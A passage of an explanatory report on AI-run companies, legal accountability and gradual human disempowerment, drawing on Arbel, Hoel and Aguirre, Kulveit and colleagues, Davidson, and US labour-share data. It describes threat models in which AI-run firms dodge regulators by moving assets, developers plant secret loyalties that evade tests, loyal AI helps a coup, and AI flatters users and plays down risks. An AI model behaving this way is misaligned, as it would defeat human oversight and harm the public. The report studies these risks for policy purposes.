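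Others object to giving software a company's powers at all. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in *Nexus* (2024) that American law already treats companies as persons, so an AI that ran one could earn money, hire people and fund politicians. Hoel (2026) makes a similar argument about Delaware in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, saying that an AI in charge of a company would inherit the rights companies have won over several hundred years.

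The draft gives humans more control than this objection suggests. The AIC, not the agent, would hold those rights, and the member could retrain the agent, take lawful profits or dissolve the company at will. The objection is stronger where the member is itself a company that nobody oversees.

American voters seem wary of giving AI independence or legal rights. In a June 2026 poll reported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, 77% of registered American voters thought AI should always be a tool that humans control, and only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. These results don't show what voters would think of a company with a human owner and an AI manager.

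### The A-corp and the machine corporation

Arbel and colleagues would give AI agents the legal form of a company for a different reason. They argue that the law can't hold anyone responsible for harm until the AI that caused it has been identified. They imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that authorised the connection.

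They distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because agents will increasingly make decisions that no human has reviewed.

An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a proposed type of company that AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It would act through a secure digital certificate, without which no contract or payment would count as its own. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents, much as a company lets a junior employee spend up to $500. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

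Arbel and colleagues expect coherent units to emerge because every agent needs resources, especially computing power. An AI manager might lose the company's money by giving the certificate to an agent with different goals, so it would have reason to check its subordinates carefully. A-corps that checked badly would run out of money and close. Paying damages would leave the surviving A-corps with fewer resources for their own goals, so they would take care to avoid harm even if none of their agents cared about the law.

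Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, expect companies run only by machines, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, to lead to more and more rights for AI at the expense of human power. Markovic's summary of their paper describes thousands of M-corps doing business in America or Europe but registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allow companies with decentralised, automated governance. When regulators pursue one M-corp, its group challenges the regulators in court, moves any assets they could reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold those assets.

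The two proposals have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Arbel and colleagues want identifiable human owners and a registry of A-corps. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control and responsibility, and a national registry that ties each agent to a human supervisor. Hoel and Aguirre also want to ban AI reasoning that people can't read.

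Arbel and colleagues disagree most with Hoel and Aguirre about whether the threat of losing money can control an AI-run company's behaviour. Arbel and colleagues assume the company must keep valuable assets where a court can take them, while Hoel and Aguirre assume it can copy itself and move its assets. Both can be right about different companies. An A-corp with a data centre has a lot to lose and can't move it quickly, whereas a company that rents its computing by the hour could have no assets left by the time a court ruled. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption of A-corps would be insufficient and propose legal mandates.

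### When breaking a rule pays

The disagreement can be reduced to a simple condition. For a company that cares only about money, breaking a rule pays when:

gain > chance of a penalty × the smaller of the fine and the reachable assets

Suppose the AIC with $1 million could gain $400,000 by breaking a pollution rule and pay the gain out before anyone noticed. The fine is $8 million, and the chance of a penalty is 25%. Because the AIC can't lose more than $1 million, its expected penalty is $250,000, which is less than the gain. Raising the fine to $80 million wouldn't change that. To deter the AIC, regulators would have to raise the chance of a penalty above 40% or find more assets to take.

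A company with $10 million would face an expected penalty of $2 million for the same offence, so it would obey. If its owner divided the money among ten companies and let one of them pollute, the expected penalty would fall back to $250,000. If that company could move all but $50,000 before a court acted, the expected penalty would fall to $12,500.

Delaware's sandbox would make this kind of splitting hard, because each new test needs a separate application. The top-up duty would also help if courts enforced it against members with money. A member that deliberately used the AIC to pollute would lose its liability shield. The condition is more worrying under a permanent law that doesn't limit how many AICs a person could form, or when the agent decided to pollute and the member never asked where the profits came from.

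The condition also leaves out an agent's willingness to obey the law for its own sake. Project Vend's shopkeeper refused requests for harmful substances without weighing possible fines. But an owner who wants higher profits may choose a model that its developer has trained more heavily to get results.

### What prison added

Human managers can make the same calculation about fines, but they also have to consider going to prison. Suppose the polluting company had a salaried manager who would want $500,000 to accept that risk. The expected cost of the offence would rise from $250,000 to $750,000, and the offence would no longer be profitable. The company's assets don't limit the threat of prison, which also falls on someone who may receive little of the gain. Prosecutors can offer the manager a shorter sentence in exchange for evidence about who gave the order.

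The threat of prison does not deter an AI manager. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that "you cannot put an AI system in jail" and that responsibility for a corporation ultimately remains tied to identifiable humans. Under Delaware's draft, a person who used an AIC to commit fraud could still go to prison, but no one would face that threat if the agent broke the law without any human ordering it or knowing about it.

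Prison may have been a weaker deterrent for large companies than Hoel and Aguirre suggest. Very few senior bankers went to prison over the 2008 financial crisis, and the cases against Knight Capital and Citigroup ended in penalties for the firms. In a small company, the person in charge is more likely to have committed the offence personally and left evidence of it. Many AICs would be small, so they would remove the threat of prison where it probably works best.

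### A person paid to be responsible

Requiring at least one responsible human could restore some of the threat of prison, unless the company paid someone to take the risk. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to prevent this. If someone with few other prospects agreed to be the polluter's accountable person for $30,000, the expected cost of the offence would fall from $750,000 to $280,000, so committing it for a gain of $400,000 would be worthwhile again.

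Companies have paid people to be directors in name only before. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held an estimated 15,000 company directorships, an average of about 25 each. A few held well over a thousand. They signed papers for businesses they knew almost nothing about, while the real owners stayed hidden. English law held them to the same duties as other directors, and a court disqualified one of them in 1999, but only after the arrangement had run for years.

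A rule could make fronts harder to use by limiting how many companies one person may answer for and requiring that person to have the power to halt the agent. A regulator could also call that person without warning and ask questions that someone who had only signed the forms would struggle to answer, such as what the company did last week, how its agent makes decisions and when they last overruled it.

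An honest appointee like the refunds director, who knows what the agents did last week only from reports, might too. Someone who could answer from their own knowledge would cost far more than $30,000 a year, and an AIC appeals to its owner partly because it doesn't need such a person.

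## Gradual disempowerment when whole economies run this way

When one retailer can't explain why it refused refunds, customers can shop elsewhere, and a regulator can ask experienced clerks at other firms what went wrong. Both become harder as more companies automate. If most shops, banks, factories and government offices ran without operators, people could lose control of far more than refunds, even though each decision to automate was sensible for the organisation that made it.

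In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could lose human influence over their main systems as AI replaces human participation step by step. This could happen even if each AI goes on doing roughly what its owner asks, whereas most earlier warnings about losing control concerned an AI that seizes power suddenly.

### Why institutions have needed people

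The argument has six steps, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a careers charity, also sets out:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems have served human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They have done so partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they could not run without people.
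3. AI that does people's work and thinking removes that need.
4. AI may outcompete people for important roles, partly because it pursues the goals it is given more ruthlessly.
5. When one system stops serving people, it pushes the others in the same direction.
6. People could end up permanently unable to influence any of them, and in the worst case might not survive.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A government funded by taxes needs people who earn money, which gives it a reason to provide schools and hospitals even if it cares little about its citizens. In the United States, more than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and on payrolls, although some of that is tax on investment income. Governments also need soldiers and police who will obey them. In October 1989, East German security forces in Leipzig stood by while about 70,000 people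 marched against the government, which fell within weeks.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or other resources, as a sign of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Such governments often spend lavishly on their citizens but give them little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its people's work less, at least in a country that still needs people for everything except its oil revenue.

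Deliberate controls would weaken too. Citizens could still vote, but ministers might rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and run services, and might not understand the services well enough to change them. Shareholders could still vote out a board. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. After that, few boards would try to overrule theirs. Customers could still refuse to buy, but those without wages would have less spending to withhold. In each case, people would keep their formal authority but lose the information they need to use it, as the refunds director did.

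A change in one system can spread to others. Suppose AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes. The government then has a reason to give them what they want, including lighter rules on automation. Media companies use AI to make programmes that hold people's attention, and some of these make it seem normal for software to decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed. Voters used to this accept more automation, which makes the government even more dependent on AI companies. None of these changes would look like a loss of control to the person who approved it.

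### What happens to a firm that keeps its overseers

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't. This claim about competition is the easiest to examine within a single firm. They give no figures for it, but an invented case shows how it could happen.

Suppose the retailer outsources its refunds to one of ten contractors that settle claims with AI agents. Each contractor pays $300,000 a year for a team that reads complaints and calls customers who were refused refunds. Without the team, the agents' faults would cost the contractor $250,000 a year in penalties and lost business. They would also do $1 million of damage to other people, mainly because the agents would refund dangerous goods, such as the sparking kettles, without warning anyone. The team prevents 80% of each loss.

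A contractor that considers only its own costs will drop the team when:

cost of oversight > share of losses prevented × losses to the firm

The team saves the contractor 0.8 × $250,000, or $200,000, which is less than the team costs. If we count everyone's losses, the team saves 0.8 × $1.25 million, or $1 million.

| Yearly cost | With the team | Without the team |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
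| Oversight team | $300,000 | None |
| Contractor's own losses | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Contractor's total | $1.85 million | $1.75 million |
| Damage to other people | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Everyone's total | $2.05 million | $2.75 million |

Dropping the team saves the contractor $100,000 a year and costs other people $800,000.

The first contractor to drop its oversight team can offer a price of $1.8 million, which is below its rivals' costs and still leaves a profit of $50,000. The retailers have little reason to refuse, since they see the price and the monthly error rate but not the fires. The other contractors then have to drop their teams or lose their customers. A manager who believed in oversight could keep the team only until the owner tired of losing contracts. Once all ten contractors have dropped their teams, competition pushes the price down towards $1.75 million, and they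 keep none of the saving. If prices had matched costs before, the retailers would pay $1 million a year less between them, and other people would suffer $8 million more damage.

The outcome depends heavily on who pays for the damage. If each contractor had to pay for just over an eighth of the damage it now leaves to others, the team would be worth its cost, and competition would favour contractors that kept their teams. Even that share could be hard to reach, since only 1% of the wrongly refused customers in the earlier example went to court.

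Better agents could leave contractors with less reason to keep the team even while it is still worth its cost. If the agents' faults did half as much harm, the team would cost $300,000 a year and still save $500,000 in total. But contractors would have no reason to keep it unless they had to pay for half of the damage to others, up from an eighth. If the harm fell to a quarter of its original level, the team would cost more than it saved, and dropping it would be reasonable.

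That last decision depends on an accurate estimate of harm, and much of the estimate comes from the team. Once the team's members have left, the contractor has fewer ways to learn that the estimate is out of date.

### Staff who can refuse

People on an oversight team might also object to an order, such as an instruction from the retailer's owner to refuse every first claim. If a hundred clerks know about the order and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If only three engineers know, it is about 6%. In practice, people are influenced by whether their colleagues speak up or stay quiet, but the number of people who know still matters.

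A hundred copies of the same AI agent offer much less protection against an improper order than a hundred clerks. If one copy accepts the order, the others probably will too. The owner can also try different wordings on one copy in private until it complies, whereas asking clerks one at a time would soon get people talking.

Obedient agents give the owner more control than clerks did. Instructions to clerks pass through managers, who soften them, and reach people who may forget or ignore them. An owner could have agents start paying every customer who missed the deadline because of illness within an hour of deciding to do so, and could have them start cheating customers just as quickly. Courts and regulators also have fewer witnesses to the owner's conduct.

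*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same reasoning to governments and armies. Even dictators need other people to run the state and fight for them, and people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. In one of the paper's examples, from October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and then his deputy refused and left office. The next in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned ten months later.

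Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group take power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build in secret loyalties that tests fail to find, and a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. Their paper concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and political strategy, which was well beyond the systems available when they wrote it in April 2025.

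They expect the public and legislators to press for AI that follows the law, so they do not expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default. But leaders have an interest in loyal systems, a crisis can cut scrutiny short, and it is hard to specify what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of their scenarios, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers argue successfully that this would harm productivity. The system later complies with legal instructions that help someone prepare a coup. The managers make much the same choice as the contractor that dropped its oversight team.

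Some remedies would build the missing check into the software. Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to follow the law and to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. They also propose spreading control of military AI among several officials and building it with systems from more than one developer.

A model that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a hundred clerks, because every copy would refuse. It would help less with orders that are unfair but possibly legal, and the owner's lawyers might well say that denying first claims was legal if customers could appeal. An AI usually has less information about the situation than an employee does, so an owner can mislead it more easily, for example by telling it that most first claims are fraudulent, which the clerks would have known was false from their own calls. An owner who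 dislikes a model's refusals can also look for a model that refuses less, or train the refusals out of one with published weights.

### Whether aligned AI would look after people better

Human overseers are a weak safeguard. For example, most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people are selfish, close-minded and often incompetent, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase their effective control over what happens. He suggests that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake.

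For much of the work in this report's examples, that seems right. An AI that noticed the sparking kettles and warned the maker would serve customers better than a tired reviewer who missed them. But "aligned" can mean that an AI does what its developer or owner wants, or that it serves the people its decisions affect. The contractors' agents could do what their owners want and still never warn anyone about the kettles, because no contractor would pay for the time.

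AI could also work for customers. If each customer had an agent that disputed every wrong refusal, the retailer's software could not have learned to target people who don't complain. The retailer would have had to pay for almost all of its mistakes, so it would have had a reason to prevent them. Davidson suggests something similar for politics, with AI that actively represents each person's interests, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind among their proposed measures.

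Much then depends on who supplies the delegates. An agent that is free to users because retailers pay for it might not pursue small claims, and its user would have trouble noticing. Davidson takes this danger seriously when he tries to make the best case for the other side. He imagines companies selling AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks because people like to hear that. Truthful systems are still on sale in his scenario, but most people dismiss their warnings.

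Research on chatbots gives some support to the worry about flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own values or lead the user to act against them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations where these effects were more likely. The paper distinguishes these individual cases from gradual disempowerment, which would be more permanent and affect whole institutions. It suggests people may have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win by adopting the AI's judgements, human values could lose influence while people still appear to be doing the work.

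### Owners, voters and courts

Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because people would still own the companies even if AI did all the work. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages heavily and give the money to people.

This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it leaves most people in a poor position. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by households. People who own little would depend on the state to redistribute income, just when the state had less need of them. Owners would also depend on courts and police to protect their property. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but someone living entirely on investments or state payments could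 not.

Davidson agrees that power could become extremely concentrated. But he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and states would lose control themselves, because truthful AI could warn them and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even if he is right, everyone outside those few dozen could still lose power.

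Formal power can also become ceremonial. British courts, ministers and tax collectors still act in the King's name, although he decides almost nothing. But some kings fought to keep their power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in the revolution of 1688. People who still hold formal power may likewise fight to keep real power, so a transfer of power to AI could involve open conflict as well as gradual change.

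Public authorities can still stop automated systems, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Regulators could also require all ten refund contractors to keep their oversight teams, which would end the competition to drop them. But regulators would need to know that the teams were worth keeping, and companies that had saved money by dropping them would lobby against the rule.

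### Why earlier machines did not have this effect

Automation has so far coincided with growing influence for ordinary people. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women between 1867 and 1918, while machines took over much of its manufacturing. Workers who left the farms found jobs in factories and offices, earned more and formed unions.

Kulveit and colleagues can explain this without giving up their argument. Mechanized factories still needed people to run them, so workers could stop production by walking out. Governments also needed mass armies and workers' taxes. A strike by the retailer's hundred clerks would have stopped refunds, but the agents would keep processing them if ten overseers went on strike.

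The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will leave people with work that others cannot do without. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and people moved to tasks the machines could not do. AI that could do nearly everything would leave them nowhere to move to, but people have wrongly predicted this of earlier technologies. In September 2026, *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) still described American unemployment as relatively low. That is evidence that people remain necessary now, but not strong evidence that they will be when AI can do most of their work.

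### Whether the process could be reversed

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that scenarios like this one treat technology as the main force in history and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and sometimes win. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, so the trend could split, stall or reverse. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI may disrupt society before such AI arrives.

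A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on a scale of 100. This causes a further loss in politics and culture, which causes another, and each round is k times as large as the one before. If k is less than 1:

total loss = 10 ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.5 the total loss is 20 points, and with k at 0.8 it is 50. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. If each loss provokes a backlash that recovers half of it, k is −0.5 and the total loss is about 7 points. Nobody has measured k, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think it is positive and perhaps large, and Jedlička gives reasons to think it is smaller or negative.

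*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a much fuller mathematical account of the feedback by modelling a person who takes advice from an AI that is optimising something other than that person's power. Such a model can make the assumptions explicit and derive their consequences, but finding out how strong the effect is in a real economy requires measurement.

Losses that stop growing may still be permanent. The retailer found it hard to bring back its clerks after ten years, and a country would face the same difficulty with its tax inspectors, engineers and judges. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms that could shape the outcome includes lock-in, in which early choices become hard to undo. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could be irreversible, mostly from general mechanisms and historical comparisons, but they have not shown that it would be.

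Davidson thinks people can safely wait, because a gradual problem will become easier to understand as it develops, and powerful AI will help to solve it. The cost-of-oversight example is a reason for caution, because each contractor saves money in the first year, while the damage appears later and elsewhere. By the time the pattern is clear, the retailers are used to the lower price and most of the people who could have explained the damage have left. Climate change has also been gradual and well understood for decades, yet governments have been slow to act. Machine corporations, if they came to exist, would make delay even more harmful, because they could use their money to resist new rules.

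### The American labour share in 2026

If people were becoming less necessary to the economy, one might expect them to receive less of its income. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. In the second quarter of 2026, the labour share in American nonfarm businesses was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). According to Crosby, it was 53.7% in the previous quarter and 63.9% in early 2000, and corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter of 2026.

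By a different measure, workers' share is below half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The 49.6% figure isn't directly comparable with the official labour share of 52.8%, partly because it counts only employees, while the official share also treats part of what self-employed people earn as pay.

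Most of the decline in the US labour share came before today's AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 percentage points lost since early 2000 were lost before companies had AI agents that could replace workers. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies with few employees, among other causes. AI may have contributed to the fall in 2026, but economists cannot separate its effect from those of a profit boom or older trends by looking at the labour share alone.

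A lower labour share also does not mean lower pay. If total income grows from $100 to $120 and the labour share falls from 55% to 50%, workers' pay rises from $55 to $60. The rest of the income still goes to people, so the figures fit Davidson's prediction of more concentrated wealth at least as well as they fit everyone losing power.

The labour share is also a poor measure of who makes decisions, because it counts the wages of a reviewer who approves whatever an agent recommends the same as those of a clerk who used to decide. Kulveit and colleagues think it is not enough by itself and propose also tracking an "AI share of GDP". This would help, but it could badly understate AI's influence if AI were cheap. At $200 a day each, the retailer's hundred clerks cost $20,000 a day. If agents settled the same 20,000 claims for ten cents each, they would make every decision in the refunds unit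 for $2,000 a day, a tenth of what the retailer used to spend on clerks.
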